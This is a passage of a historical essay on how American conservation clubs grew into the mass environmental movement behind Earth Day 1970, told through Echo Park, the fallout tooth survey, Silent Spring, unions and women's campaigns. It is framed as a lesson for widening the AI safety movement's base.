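# Earth Day 1970: how environmentalism grew beyond the conservation clubs, and what AI safety could learn from it

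## Conservation before the 1960s and who belonged to it

On 22 April 1970, about 20 million Americans, a tenth of the population, joined the demonstrations and open lectures of the first Earth Day, according to Harvard Gazette's *The culture of Earth Day* (2020). Ten years earlier, the older conservation groups had a total of about 123,000 members, or roughly one American in 1,500, according to the encyclopedia entry *Environmental Movement*. How did a cause supported by small clubs gain a mass following within about a decade, and how much of that growth did anyone plan?

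People in AI safety now have a practical interest in this history. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Many in the field worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Much of the early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation. The AI safety movement is still small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at a San Francisco protest in March 2026 at between a few dozen and a couple hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Some organizers want to bring in people who worry about jobs, children and data centers. The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a popular movement might drop existential risk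 and ruin the field's credibility as a source of expertise. American conservationists had a similar argument about who belonged in their clubs and which problems the clubs should take on.

### Conservation, preservation and the dam at Echo Park

Americans in the 1950s used the word "conservation" for two different aims. Conservation in the strict sense means managing forests, water and wildlife for long-term use, the aim of early twentieth-century reformers. Preservation means keeping wild places free from development, the aim of clubs such as the Sierra Club. Environmentalism, which combined protecting nature with concern about pollution, health and city life, came later. The historian Adam Rome told the Harvard Gazette that nobody used the phrase "environmental movement" until around 1970.

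Conservationists and preservationists could work together for years, until someone proposed a dam. Echo Park lies in Dinosaur National Monument on the border of Utah and Colorado, where the Yampa meets the Green River beneath 800-foot rock walls. Because it was inside the monument, the National Park Service had a duty to leave it "unimpaired for the enjoyment of future generations". Sandiford's *Bernard DeVoto and His Forgotten Contribution to Echo Park* recounts that in 1943 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that builds dams in the West, nevertheless claimed Echo Park and nearby Split Mountain as dam sites.

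The Bureau had a conservation argument for the dam. The dry states of the upper Colorado needed stored water, and a reservoir in a deep, narrow canyon loses less to evaporation because its surface is small. The Bureau estimated the saving at up to 350,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). The principle of long-term use allowed such a dam, and if the estimate was right, the principle was a reason to build it. A preservationist had to argue that some canyons should stay as they are even when flooding them would be useful. John Muir, the Sierra Club's founder, had made that argument about Hetch Hetchy, a valley in Yosemite National Park, but San Francisco won the right to dam it in 1913.

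Secretary of the Interior Oscar Chapman endorsed the Echo Park project on 27 June 1950. Less than four weeks later, the writer Bernard DeVoto attacked it in the *Saturday Evening Post*, which had a circulation of more than four million. His campaign is a good early example of framing, the choice of which harm, victim and remedy to put first when describing a problem. While Western politicians and newspapers talked about a region's water supply and the outsiders who wanted to block it, DeVoto described a raid on the entire national park system, which every American partly owned, and offered writing to Congress as the remedy. When the *Denver Post* wrote that the West should do as it pleased with its scenery, he answered that the parks "are our scenery".

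It helped that so many readers now knew the parks. Early visitors had mostly been the wealthy and adventurous, but after the war middle-class families had cars and paid vacations. According to *Dinosaur Dammed* (Jenson, 2014), the parks had three million visitors in 1930 and 62 million in 1955. Few of these visitors had seen Dinosaur, and DeVoto may never have seen it either, as Sandiford knows of no record of a visit.

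Letters about the Echo Park dam came in two waves, in 1950 and 1954. In December 1953 a new Secretary of the Interior, Douglas McKay, recommended the dam to President Eisenhower, and its opponents shifted from defending the scenery to challenging the Bureau's arithmetic. As they questioned its evaporation figure, the Bureau lowered it from 350,000 acre-feet to 300,000, then to 114,000, and by April 1954 to 25,000. By the beginning of 1955 Congress had received about ten thousand letters, 80 to 1 against the dam. Nine groups, including the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society, campaigned together as the Council of Conservationists. *Echo Park Dam Proposal Is Defeated* (Floyd, 2023) dates their victory to 11 April 1956.

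The conservationists had saved only Dinosaur National Monument. According to Axios' *When conservationists chose Dinosaur National Monument over Glen Canyon* (2025), the Sierra Club was busy with existing parks and at first objected little to another dam site on the Colorado, outside the park system. The Bureau built Glen Canyon Dam there, and its reservoir now covers cave drawings and old family dwellings.

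Historians often date the modern movement from the fight over Echo Park. Young (2008), in *From Conservation to Environment*, credits it with a new kind of politics, in which the Sierra Club openly confronted federal agencies and appealed to the public's emotions. This is persuasive about how the club changed but less so about the public, whose attention mostly faded after the fight. Rome (2003), in *Give Earth a Chance*, cites a survey in which the number of magazine articles on environmental issues rose slightly from 1955 to 1957, probably because of Echo Park, and then fell back to its early 1950s level.

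### Members, sponsors and patrons

During the fight over the dam, Michael Straus, the head of the Bureau of Reclamation, jeered at its opponents as "long distance protectors" in "air-conditioned caves overlooking Central Park". Straus wanted the dam built, but his jibe had some truth in it.

The Sierra Club began in California in 1892 with 182 members, and for decades it focused on mountaineering and national parks. It had 3,500 members in 1940, 6,772 in 1950 and 16,066 in 1960, according to figures the club supplied to Coley and Schachle (2021) for *Growing the Green Giant*. The club did not open its first chapter outside California until 1950, according to its own timeline.

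To join the Sierra Club, a newcomer needed two sponsors and then the approval of a membership committee. In Los Angeles the club also expected applicants to attend a dinner at a downtown cafeteria, where members watched them and judged their character. In the McCarthy era, an accusation of communism was enough to defeat an application. The Sierra Club Angeles Chapter's *Discrimination and Integration at the Angeles Chapter* describes the case of Elizabeth Porter, a Black schoolteacher who had hiked with the chapter and applied in 1959. No rule excluded her, but the committee turned her down, and some leaders threatened to resign if she got in. Her supporters had to appeal to the national board, whose president was one of her sponsors, and the board admitted her. By 1960 the chapter had about 4,000 members, a quarter of the whole club.

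Coley and Schachle report that the club had dropped the sponsorship rule by 1960, and say this played a critical part in the growth that followed. But membership had already more than doubled during the 1950s, with the rule in force. Michael McCloskey, who later ran the club, recalled in a memoir from the Forest History Society (2016) that even in the 1960s the club had no organized recruiting program. Most new members simply wrote in and asked to join. Dropping the rule surely helped by removing an obstacle, but it doesn't explain why so many strangers were writing in.

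The Audubon societies started with two Boston socialites, Harriet Hemenway and her cousin Mina Hall, who founded the Massachusetts society in 1896. Within two years fifteen other states and the District of Columbia had one, according to Linda Hall Library's *Drawn from Nature*. The early societies wanted to stop hunters from killing birds for the hat trade, and the national society still focused mainly on wildlife into the 1950s.

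The Wilderness Society, founded in 1935, was deliberately small. According to EBSCO, co-founder Robert Marshall wanted a tight group of "thoroughly earnest" wilderness lovers, while the scientist Aldo Leopold wanted it open to people looking for places to study plants and animals. Even Leopold's broader version was hardly a plan for a mass movement.

By 1962 Audubon had about 41,000 members and the Wilderness Society 27,000, according to a table by the writer Kirkpatrick Sale, reproduced in UC Santa Barbara's *Lecture Notes on Environmental Issues*. Both figures are best treated as rough, since the same table lists 20,000 Sierra Club members in 1959, well above the club's own count for 1960.

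Rich donors did much of what a larger membership might have done. Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Brothers Fund Supports Modern Environmentalism* describes how Laurance Rockefeller gave regularly from the 1940s to the people who were building nature centers for children. In 1958 the family's fund agreed in principle to give $100,000 for more centers, and in 1961 the operation merged into Audubon. The family also had political access. When DeVoto complained in print in 1953 that the government was badly underfunding the parks, John D. Rockefeller Jr. was among those who then wrote to Eisenhower. A club with donors like these could get a hearing in Washington without a large membership, which may have made it less interested in recruiting one.

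The agenda was also narrow. The Sierra Club's timeline for 1940 to 1960 is a list of parks, wilderness areas and dams: Kings Canyon, San Gorgonio, Glacier, Grand Teton, Olympic, Dinosaur. According to the encyclopedia entry *The Sierra Club*, the club revised its statement of purpose in 1951 and removed the promise to make the mountains accessible. The new wording referred to protecting "scenic resources", a term that would not normally include a city's air. Audubon's magazine did warn about the insecticide DDT in 1945, according to Audubon's own timeline, but this was unusual.

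The conservation clubs left smoke, sewage and workplace dust to others. Rome points out that by the end of the Progressive Era, around 1920, several professions had environmental problems on their agenda, from civil engineering to industrial hygiene. Their members had expertise but no mass following, and the clubs' followers read mostly about mountains and birds. A steelworker who breathed bad air all day could have agreed with everything in the *Sierra Club Bulletin* but found little in it about conditions at the mill.

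### The exception: the Izaak Walton League

The Izaak Walton League had already shown that a conservation group could attract a mass membership. Fifty-four hunters and fishermen decided to start it over lunch at the Chicago Athletic Association on 14 January 1922, and named it after the seventeenth-century English writer on angling. They were mostly middle-income business and professional people, with no ties to the wildlife establishment in the East. Within three years the League had more than 100,000 members, while the Sierra Club and Audubon each had 7,000 or fewer, according to *The Will of Dilg* (Fox, 2001).

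Its leader, Will Dilg, was an advertising man who borrowed his methods from fraternal clubs such as Rotary and Kiwanis, which were then spreading across the country. The League hired a former office manager from Kiwanis headquarters. Local chapters offered friendship and a sense of public service, along with fishing stories and, despite Prohibition, alcohol. In April 1924 alone, the League gained 124 chapters.

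Dilg also took up subjects that the older groups considered outside their work. In 1921 Audubon's president, T. Gilbert Pearson, had admitted that he knew nothing about a park issue and feared it would pull him away from "our main line". Dilg's magazine ran articles on forest fires, drained marshes and, above all, dirty water, because it was bad for fishing. EBSCO's *Izaak Walton League of America* records that the League judged three-quarters of the country's waters polluted in a 1927 national survey and led a push for sewage plants near the Cedar River in Iowa. An interest in fishing had thus led a conservation group to take up sewage four decades before Earth Day.

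The League was broader than the other clubs, but it was not a cross-section of the country. Dilg boasted that it consisted of "HE MEN". Its rich patrons included three directors of a big Chicago bank who had each given close to $10,000. Dilg sought women's support outside the League, from the General Federation of Women's Clubs, which had two million members, far more than the League. The Federation endorsed his campaign for a wildlife refuge along 300 miles of the upper Mississippi, and Congress approved the refuge in 1924.

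The League's expansion did not last. Dilg had spent nearly twice what the League took in, and the 1926 convention replaced him. Hillegas-Elting's *Izaak Walton League in Oregon* puts peak membership at 175,000 in 1928, while the League's own *90 Years of Conservation Success* puts it at more than 100,000 in 1924. By the early 1930s, according to the League, membership had fallen to 20,000. The League blames the Depression, which is plausible, since brotherhood may not have been a strong enough reason to keep paying dues when money was short.

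### Four ways to measure a wider base

A movement's founding constituency is the people who start it and first supply its members, money and spokespeople. The Wilderness Society's was Marshall's circle, and the League's was 54 anglers in Chicago. Widening the base means growing beyond such people, which can be measured by counting four separate things.

1. Membership: who joins. Dues are easy to count and a poor guide to effort, since a Sierra Club member, as Coley and Schachle note, need do nothing except pay.
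2. Participation: who takes part, whether or not they belong to anything. Those who wrote to Congress about Echo Park count here, and so do people who march or go to a lecture.
3. Public opinion: who agrees when a pollster asks. Magazine coverage is a stand-in for attention at best, and people can pay attention to a cause they dislike.
4. Range of issues: which problems people count as part of the cause. The League added sewage to fish. The Echo Park coalition brought in a great many letter writers and still fought about a park.

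Growth on one of these need not bring growth on the others, as Audubon's work with schoolchildren shows. Around 1910 Pearson began enrolling whole classes as Junior Audubon clubs. Each child paid ten cents and received a button and a set of leaflets with colored bird pictures, together worth about twice the fee. Donors covered the difference, first Mrs. Russell Sage with $5,000 a year and then an anonymous giver with $20,000. *Notes and News* (1921), a column in the ornithologists' journal *The Auk*, reported 229,787 children in 5,851 clubs for the year to June 1921. Thousands more had applied but got their dimes back because the donors' money had run out.

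Audubon's ordinary membership in those years was 7,000 at most, so the children outnumbered the members by more than thirty to one. Participation was already on a mass scale, though the society itself was small and concerned only with birds. The children did not join in great numbers when they grew up. The column recorded 1,676,743 enrollments over eleven years. Some children must have enrolled more than once, but if even one enrollment in twenty had produced a lasting adult member, Audubon would have had more than 80,000 members from that source alone. In 1962 it had about half that many from all sources.

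## Pollution and health bring in new groups, 1945 to 1969

From the end of 1958, children in St. Louis could earn a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science" by donating a baby tooth. Scientists wanted the teeth because they might contain fallout from nuclear tests. Junior Audubon children had earned buttons too, but in St. Louis the concern was for the children themselves rather than for the birds in Audubon's leaflets.

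In the quarter century after the Second World War, many Americans came to see pollution as something that got into their homes and bodies. The issue drew in mothers, doctors and union officials who might never have joined the Sierra Club. Some of them had worked on pollution for years before the conservation clubs took it up.

### Baby teeth in St. Louis

A nuclear explosion pushes radioactive material into the stratosphere, and rain and snow gradually bring it down. One of the most hazardous products is strontium-90, which takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, so plants take up both from the soil, cows eat the plants, and both pass into the milk. A child who drinks the milk builds both into growing bones and teeth. About half the strontium-90 in the human diet came from milk, according to the Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby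 Tooth Survey*, a booklet from about 1960.

Milk teeth were a good substitute for bone samples, which nobody could take from thousands of healthy children. They form before birth and in infancy, keep the strontium they absorbed then, and fall out on their own from about the age of six. In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that scientists collect them around the world.

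People in St. Louis had a reason to take up the idea, because a 1956 report by the US Public Health Service had suggested that the region was a "hot spot" for radioactivity. In the spring of 1958, scientists at Washington University, including the biologist Barry Commoner, and other residents founded the Committee for Nuclear Information. Edna Gellhorn, a former president of the city's League of Women Voters, organized the founding meeting. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the 185 charter members included 93 women, 36 doctors, nine ministers and three rabbis.

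The committee started its tooth survey that December under Louise Reiss, a physician. Women volunteers gave out forms through the schools, so early on nearly every household with children had one. Parents could also pick up a form at a library, church, drugstore or dentist's office. Children's television shows such as *Romper Room* publicized the survey, and schools held "Tooth Roundups". In the spring of 1960 the mayor proclaimed a Tooth Survey Week, and 10,000 teeth came in within a month. The Public Health Service, whose report had helped cause the alarm, gave $197,454 for the laboratory work. By 1970 the volunteers had collected more than 300,000 teeth, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*.

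Reiss published the first results in *Science* in 1961 as *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (deciduous teeth are milk teeth). They came from 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. The main finding was that teeth and bones grown in the same surroundings contained strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, so a tooth was a fair record of what had gone into the skeleton. The study also showed that volunteers could gather enough teeth to monitor a whole city. The teeth could prove exposure, though Reiss had not shown that any child was ill. Exposure alone was probably enough to alarm many parents.

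In later analyses, the teeth of children born in 1957 had about 14 times as much strontium-90, relative to calcium, as those of children born in 1949. Breast-fed children had about a quarter less than bottle-fed children, as one would expect if much of the strontium-90 came from cow's milk.

The survey's effect on policy is harder to establish. In 1963 the committee announced that children's uptake of strontium-90 had risen thirty-fold since 1951, and soon afterwards the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing above ground. The UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* credits the survey with leading to the treaty, and cites a fifty-fold rise between children born in 1950 and children born in 1963. President Kennedy cannot have seen the fifty-fold figure, because the children born in 1963 kept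 their milk teeth until about 1969. But he did take an interest in the work. Reiss's son remembers answering the telephone in the spring of 1962 when the president called to speak to his mother.

Kennedy also faced pressure from Women Strike for Peace. On 1 November 1961, Rome recounts, about 50,000 women in sixty cities left their cooking and cleaning for the day to lobby and march against the arms race, many of them pushing baby carriages. Their group demanded "Pure Milk, Not Poison".

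The fallout campaign showed families that pollution could harm their own children. Mothers and doctors spoke for the campaign, and their concern was health rather than outdoor recreation or scenery. It also had a simple demand, that governments stop testing nuclear weapons. After the treaty, the St. Louis group renamed itself the Committee for Environmental Information and turned to other kinds of pollution.

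### *Silent Spring*

Rachel Carson, a biologist and popular writer on the sea, described how pesticides, above all DDT, reached people's food by a similar route. Her *Silent Spring* appeared in *The New Yorker* and then as a book in 1962. DDT breaks down slowly and dissolves in fat far better than in water, so an animal that swallows it tends to store it. The concentration rises at each step of the food chain, because a small fish keeps much of the DDT from all the plankton it eats, and a bird then eats many of those fish.

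One of Carson's clearest examples was Clear Lake in California, where a campaign to kill gnats had put DDD, a close chemical relative of DDT, into the water. The dose was at most about 0.02 parts per million. Plankton contained about 5 parts per million, and the fat of dead grebes, a fish-eating bird, contained 1,600, or 80,000 times the concentration in the water. People also eat at the end of food chains, so the example mattered even to readers who didn't care about birds.

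Some readers of *Silent Spring* were already nervous about their food. Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, news that some growers had sprayed cranberries with a cancer-causing weedkiller set off a boycott. The book spent 31 weeks on the *New York Times* best-seller list, according to *Environmental Movement*, and the Harvard Gazette puts its sales at a million copies in two years.

Women's organizations helped turn these readers into a lobby. Rome names the American Association of University Women, the Garden Club of America and the General Federation of Women's Clubs among the most active. The Federation had also backed Will Dilg's wildlife refuge in 1924. Its members and others wrote pamphlets based on the book, sent letters to newspapers and lobbied politicians. Carson had cultivated these supporters, and through them she gained a national network that already existed.

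The chemical industry fought back. Velsicol, a maker of insecticides, warned Carson's publisher that it might sue, and Monsanto printed a parody about a country overrun by insects. Some critics called her hysterical, but the industry also made the serious argument that insecticides saved crops and, by killing the mosquitoes that carry malaria, saved lives. Carson objected to spraying insecticides widely with little knowledge of the consequences, but she had not asked for an end to all of them.

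Kennedy told his science advisers to report on pesticides. In May 1963 they largely supported Carson and recommended that the country aim to eliminate the most persistent pesticides. The federal government did not ban most uses of DDT until 1972, but Carson had given campaigners a remedy that regulators could write into a rule, which was to restrict particular uses of a particular chemical.

The remedy did less for farmworkers. Chad Montrie, the historian who wrote *The Myth of Silent Spring*, argues that Carson paid little attention to those who were Mexican and Mexican American. He told Webster (2018), in *Prof. Chad Montrie Challenges “The Myth of Silent Spring” in New Book*, that growers answered her criticism by switching to pesticides that broke down sooner. These were safer for shoppers but more poisonous to the workers, and by the mid-1960s 71 percent of migrant farmworkers had symptoms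 of chemical poisoning. Without an earlier figure for comparison, we can't tell how much of the harm came from the switch, but the 71 percent does show that a change made in the name of health could leave a large group of people in danger.

The United Farm Workers published a pamphlet called "The Poisons We Eat", asked consumers to boycott table grapes, and won contracts that restricted pesticide use. Montrie says most mainstream environmental organizations kept their distance.

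### Smoke, sewage and the housewives

In late October 1948, a layer of warm air trapped fumes from a zinc works over Donora, a Pennsylvania mill town of about 14,000 people. Twenty people died and some 6,000 fell ill. The labor historian Jeremy Brecher writes that the disaster led the recently founded United Steelworkers to recognize how closely health inside the plant was tied to the environment of the surrounding towns. The union supported the federal Clean Air Act of 1963.

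By the 1960s, people with no connection to a mill were also campaigning against smoke. In New York, Hazel Henderson handed leaflets to other mothers during daily walks in the park with her baby daughter. Her group, Citizens for Clean Air, soon had more than 20,000 members, about three-quarters of them women. That was more members than the Sierra Club had in 1960.

Officials often treated such women as a nuisance. In 1966, a project engineer told one of the Californians who came to oppose a highway, "Get back in your kitchen, lady, and let me build my road!" Michelle Madoff, a founder of Pittsburgh's Group Against Smog and Pollution, expected to be dismissed as a "hysterical Squirrel Hill housewife in tennis shoes". Activists like Madoff learned the technical material and testified at government hearings.

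Rome's explanation of why housewives became involved in these years begins with the suburbs. Every year builders cleared an area about the size of Rhode Island, often including the woods where children played. Many of the new houses depended on septic tanks, which failed in large numbers, and in some subdivisions detergent foam came out of the kitchen faucet. Women could present their complaints about the water as part of looking after their families, even when they spoke at public hearings. *Good Housekeeping* called the clean-up of rivers "the biggest housekeeping chore facing the nation today".

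The League of Women Voters, which had made water a national focus in 1956, was especially good at showing people how water pollution affected their own towns. In Idaho Falls, where the League wanted a sewage treatment plant, its members put flyers about polluted drinking water on every restaurant menu in town and persuaded milkmen to deliver leaflets. They also put up road signs with the words "It's a shocker!" to direct people to the sewage outlet on the Snake River.

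These groups brought a great many women into the cause but did not yet broaden it by race or class. Rome describes the activists as overwhelmingly white and mostly well educated, with husbands in white-collar or professional jobs.

Smoke and dirty water cross city limits, so local campaigners had good reason to want help from Washington. In 1960 President Eisenhower vetoed a clean-water bill, calling water pollution "a uniquely local blight". Kennedy and Johnson rejected that view. The laws of the mid-1960s made air and water quality a federal responsibility, and two new agencies, one for air and one for water, researched and publicized the problem. Rome concedes that these laws were too weak to solve it.

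### The unions' head start

Trade unions' concern with pollution grew out of decades of bargaining over dust, fumes and poisons at work. Olga Madar of the United Auto Workers (UAW) told Congress that better health in the plant meant little if a worker went home to a polluted neighborhood. Gibson (2014), in *They Reach an Audience We Do Not*, finds that union officials were frequently testifying for clean-water programs by 1958. The Steelworkers and the Oil, Chemical, and Atomic Workers were both active on pollution by then.

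The auto workers did the most. In 1965 they held a large conference called United Action for Clean Water. In 1967 they set up a conservation department under Madar and called for tough federal limits on exhaust from the cars their members built. The next year their president, Walter Reuther, proposed spending $100 billion on a five-year "war on pollution". Midwestern auto workers had also campaigned since World War II for protection from cancer-causing chemicals, according to research by the historian Josiah Rector summarized in Legal Planet's *Working-class Environmentalism* (2014).

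The Sierra Club was slower. Gibson found that general pollution reached its board's agenda only once before 1969, at the end of 1966, when the board referred a resolution on air pollution to a committee. The board took a year to reach a position on pesticides, and its decision in 1964 was about spraying in parks and wilderness. Older members feared that new subjects would distract the club from protecting land. The staff, led by Michael McCloskey, began to see clean air as important from about 1966, but the volunteers on the board were more cautious.

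Unions did not support every kind of protection. West Coast loggers opposed the creation of Redwood National Park because they feared for their jobs. The UAW supported it, which was easier because its own members' jobs were not at stake. But the auto workers also wanted cleaner exhausts, which did affect their industry, and Reuther argued that cleaner engines and more mass transit could keep them employed.

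### One movement or several?

In the conventional account, environmentalism grew out of conservation, as an existing movement to protect parks and forests took on wider concerns. American Heritage describes the environmentalists of the 1950s as "birdwatchers" with little influence, until Carson and the Sierra Club's David Brower brought about a "sea change". The historian William Cronon uses the same phrase for a slower process, in which the older conservation tradition was changing by the mid-1960s as environmentalism emerged.

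Rome gives a more social explanation in *Give Earth a Chance*. He argues that postwar wealth, new hazards and the spread of ecological ideas explain why environmentalism arose after the war, but not why it took off in the 1960s. To explain its growth in that decade, he points to liberals, middle-class women and the young.

The liberals were looking for a political purpose in a country that was already rich. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that Americans had plenty of things to buy but too few of the goods that only a government could provide, such as clean air. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), Galbraith imagined a family driving out in an air-conditioned car to picnic beside a polluted stream. Advisers who shared this view shaped Johnson's program, and he signed almost three hundred conservation and beautification measures.

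Young people were the last of these groups to take up the environment. The 1962 manifesto of Students for a Democratic Society, the leading radical student group, mentioned nature only in a warning about the exploitation of natural resources. Late in the decade some radicals became concerned about the environment, partly because American forces were spraying forests and rice fields in Vietnam with defoliants. In May 1969 the National Guard cleared a park that students and residents had planted on university land in Berkeley, and a young man was killed. Hippie communes also spread the idea of a simpler life closer to the land, but many on the student left still saw the environment as a distraction from social justice.

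As evidence of timing, Rome notes that Sierra Club membership doubled between 1960 and 1965 and tripled in the next five years, while magazine coverage of environmental issues rose by more than 300 percent from the late 1950s to the late 1960s. These figures fit the argument but cannot show how much each of the three groups contributed. Rome's later book on Earth Day, excerpted in Macmillan's *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, adds scientists and conservationists, for a total of five critical groups. Neither list includes workers, although the earlier essay acknowledges that several unions supported the cause.

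The historian Robert Gottlieb thinks that accounts of environmentalism which begin with parks and forests leave out much of its history. *Forcing the Spring* (Gottlieb 2005) traces environmentalism to several social movements that responded to cities and industry from the 1890s on. One of the book's leading figures is Alice Hamilton, a physician who helped identify the new industrial poisons. When Gottlieb mentioned her to a staff member at a large environmental group, the staff member didn't know who she was. Gottlieb later told a friend in public health that this was like never having heard of John Muir, and the friend asked who Muir was.

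Montrie goes further and argues that workers, minorities and immigrants largely drove the movement, long before 1962. In nineteenth-century Lowell and Lawrence, textile mills poured chemicals into rivers already full of sewage, and he sees the efforts to clean up those rivers as the start of environmental consciousness in the United States. He also points to the people of southern Appalachia who fought strip-mining in the 1960s and 1970s. The Conversation's *How coal miners and factory workers helped found the environmental movement* follows him in crediting auto, oil, chemical and mining unions with helping to start the movement.

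Gottlieb and Montrie are right that concern about pollution did not begin with Carson's suburban readers, as the unions' record shows. The claim that all these people belonged to one movement is less convincing. If Hamilton's admirers had never heard of Muir, and Muir's had never heard of Hamilton, they can hardly have thought of themselves as part of the same movement. Gottlieb himself writes that the campaigns for nature and the campaigns to improve everyday life were mostly separate and had different constituencies.

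Robert Marshall had tried to connect them in the 1930s. He wanted the Wilderness Society to be a tight group, but he also wanted the government to subsidize poor people's trips to public forests. In 1937 his friend Catherine Bauer, a housing and planning expert, told him that factory workers had the most to gain from wilderness and could broaden its political support. The society's director worried about the influence of "radicals" like Bauer. After Marshall died in 1939, the society kept his ideas about protecting land but dropped his social program. In 1960 Bauer, by then Catherine Bauer Wurster, was still writing about "spreading pollution" for Eisenhower's commission on national goals.

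Denis Hayes, the chief organizer of Earth Day, also remembers the causes of the 1960s as separate. In The Daily Climate's *How Earth Day gave birth to environmental movement*, he recalls that people thought of themselves as freeway groups, air pollution groups or bird groups, and that the president of Audubon once demanded to know what clean air had to do with birds. Hayes has an interest in crediting Earth Day with uniting these groups, but Gibson, who has no such stake, also finds that unions and conservationists pursued similar reforms "along separate tracks".

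Some of these causes had begun to join before 1970. The St. Louis committee had moved from fallout to pollution in general, and at the end of the 1960s the League of Women Voters brought almost forty labor, municipal and conservation groups into a Citizens Crusade for Clean Water. The events of 1970 mainly sped up the joining of several causes that were already growing. The Sierra Club did start with a small elite and widen, but its growth does not account for the pollution campaigns. Those campaigns had their own members and experts, and steelworkers in Donora knew smoke was dangerous without hearing it from conservationists.

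### The spill and the fire of 1969

On 28 January 1969 a Union Oil well off Santa Barbara, California, blew out. It spilled the equivalent of 100,000 barrels and killed thousands of seabirds and mammals, according to the Harvard Gazette. Newspapers and television stations across the country showed pictures of the blackened beaches. Thousands of residents of a normally Republican city joined rallies and pickets, and women led a new group called Get Oil Out, or GOO. Some students attacked the office of a bank with close ties to Union Oil. The spill brought together people who had rarely been on the same side, because conservationists were upset about the dead birds, homeowners were upset about the ruined beaches, and radicals opposed the oil company.

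Five months later, on 22 June, oil and debris on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire. Firefighters put it out in about half an hour. The fire did roughly $50,000 in damage, mostly to railroad bridges, and the local newspapers gave it little space. *Time* magazine reported on the river in August, but its photograph of a burning boat came from a much larger fire in 1952.

Later writers often pair the spill with the river fire. The Harvard Gazette calls the spill the main trigger of Earth Day and mentions the river among the other disturbances of the time, while Gibson lists the fire among the events that galvanized the nation. There is good evidence of national outrage over the spill in 1969, but the fire became famous mostly afterwards. Rome's essay on the decade discusses the spill at some length and omits the fire. The Cuyahoga had burned repeatedly since the 1860s, and a 1952 fire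 that caused more than a million dollars' worth of damage had remained a local story.

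## How the national teach-in was organized, September 1969 to April 1970

In August 1969 Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, went to California to see the damage the Santa Barbara oil spill had done to the coast. According to the U.S. Senate's *Gaylord Nelson Promotes the First Earth Day*, the damage outraged him, and the people who had turned out to clean it up impressed him. Nelson had been trying to interest Washington in environmental problems for years. In 1963 he persuaded President Kennedy to make a conservation tour of the country, but on the day it began the Senate ratified the nuclear test ban treaty, which fallout campaigners had wanted. As Nelson recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *Earth Day*, the press covered the treaty instead of the tour.

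### A senator borrows the teach-in

On a flight to Berkeley during the 1969 trip, Nelson read a magazine article about teach-ins against the Vietnam War. A teach-in is a day or night of open lectures and debate on a public issue. The first took place at the University of Michigan in March 1965, when the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins and some 50 colleagues wanted to protest without seeming to neglect their students. "Instead of teaching out, we'll teach in," Sahlins proposed. About 3,500 students and faculty came to the debates, lectures, films and music, according to Scott's *Evolution of activism*.

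A teach-in suited Nelson's aim of drawing large numbers, because people can attend one before they have made up their minds, while a protest march mostly attracts those who already have. In *How the First Earth Day Came About*, Nelson wrote that he hoped to combine the energy of antiwar students with the general public's worries about the environment, and so force the issue onto the political agenda. He used the students' method without adopting their politics. New York Public Library's *Informed Archives* (2017) notes that he was quick to describe the event as educational, non-partisan and non-radical because he wanted broad support.

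Nelson announced the plan that September in a speech to a new conservation group in Seattle. *What happened to the environmental movement?* (Lemann, 2013) dates the speech to 20 September, while *Tracing Earth Day's Origins*, on the website Gaylord Nelson, Founder of Earth Day, dates it to 9 September. Nelson was then thinking of colleges, and he told his listeners that young people could do for the environment what they had done for civil rights and against the war. But six days after the speech he also put the idea to a union, the United Auto Workers, at a meeting in Atlantic City.

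The wire services picked up the story, newspapers across the country reprinted it, and *Time* ran a small notice on 10 October. High school teachers, churches, community groups and elementary school pupils soon wrote to Nelson's office. The news coverage had spread the proposal well beyond the colleges before Nelson had any organizing staff.

In November Nelson formed a steering committee and made Paul McCloskey, a Republican congressman from California, its co-chair. (He was not the Michael McCloskey who ran the Sierra Club's staff.) In *'Ecology Movement' Had a Modest Start*, Brooten (1970), a reporter for the *Philadelphia Bulletin*, writes that the aim was to make the committee bipartisan. We can't measure how many Republicans took part because of McCloskey, but his presence made it harder to dismiss the teach-in as a Democratic project or as another antiwar protest. That was a real danger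 because the event took its name from a form of antiwar protest.

On 11 November Nelson's office announced the date, 22 April 1970. It was chosen for college students and fell between spring break and final exams at most colleges. Nelson hadn't planned on the schools, but the date also suited them very well because it was a Wednesday, when the country's schoolchildren would be in class. A weekday was inconvenient for people with jobs.

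### Hayes and the Washington office

Nelson set up a non-profit company, Environmental Teach-In, Inc., separate from his Senate office, to handle the mail. Its national coordinator was Denis Hayes, a 25-year-old former president of the Stanford student body. Hayes had grown up in a paper-mill town in Washington State that was known for its stench for 25 miles around. In the fall of 1969 he was a graduate student at Harvard's Kennedy School. He told The Daily Climate that he flew to Washington for a 15-minute courtesy call on Nelson, stayed more than two hours, and went home with permission to organize the teach-in in Boston. A few days later Nelson's chief of staff telephoned to ask if he would drop out of Harvard and organize it nationwide.

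Hayes hired people who had worked in the civil rights and Chicano movements and in Robert Kennedy's presidential campaign. They knew how to organize, but few had a background in conservation. Bryce Hamilton, who was responsible for the high schools, was a 28-year-old former Peace Corps volunteer who had left a job at a hunger charity. *Young Activists Plan Wide Environmental Protest* (Hill, 1970), a *New York Times* report, describes about 20 of the staff working 12 to 15 hours a day in a cluttered ten-room suite above a Chinese restaurant, with help from local volunteers. Some of the full-time staff earned $125 a week.

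The budget was small, though accounts of it differ. Hill reported at the start of March that the office had been running on about $50,000 from several conservation foundations and contributions raised by a New York stockbroker, Daniel Lufkin. *A Grassroots Movement*, on the Gaylord Nelson website, gives $124,000 for the whole effort, and *The Spirit of the First Earth Day* (Lewis 1990) gives about $190,000. Even the highest figure comes to less than one cent for each of the 20 million people usually said to have taken part, so money spent in Washington can't explain the turnout.

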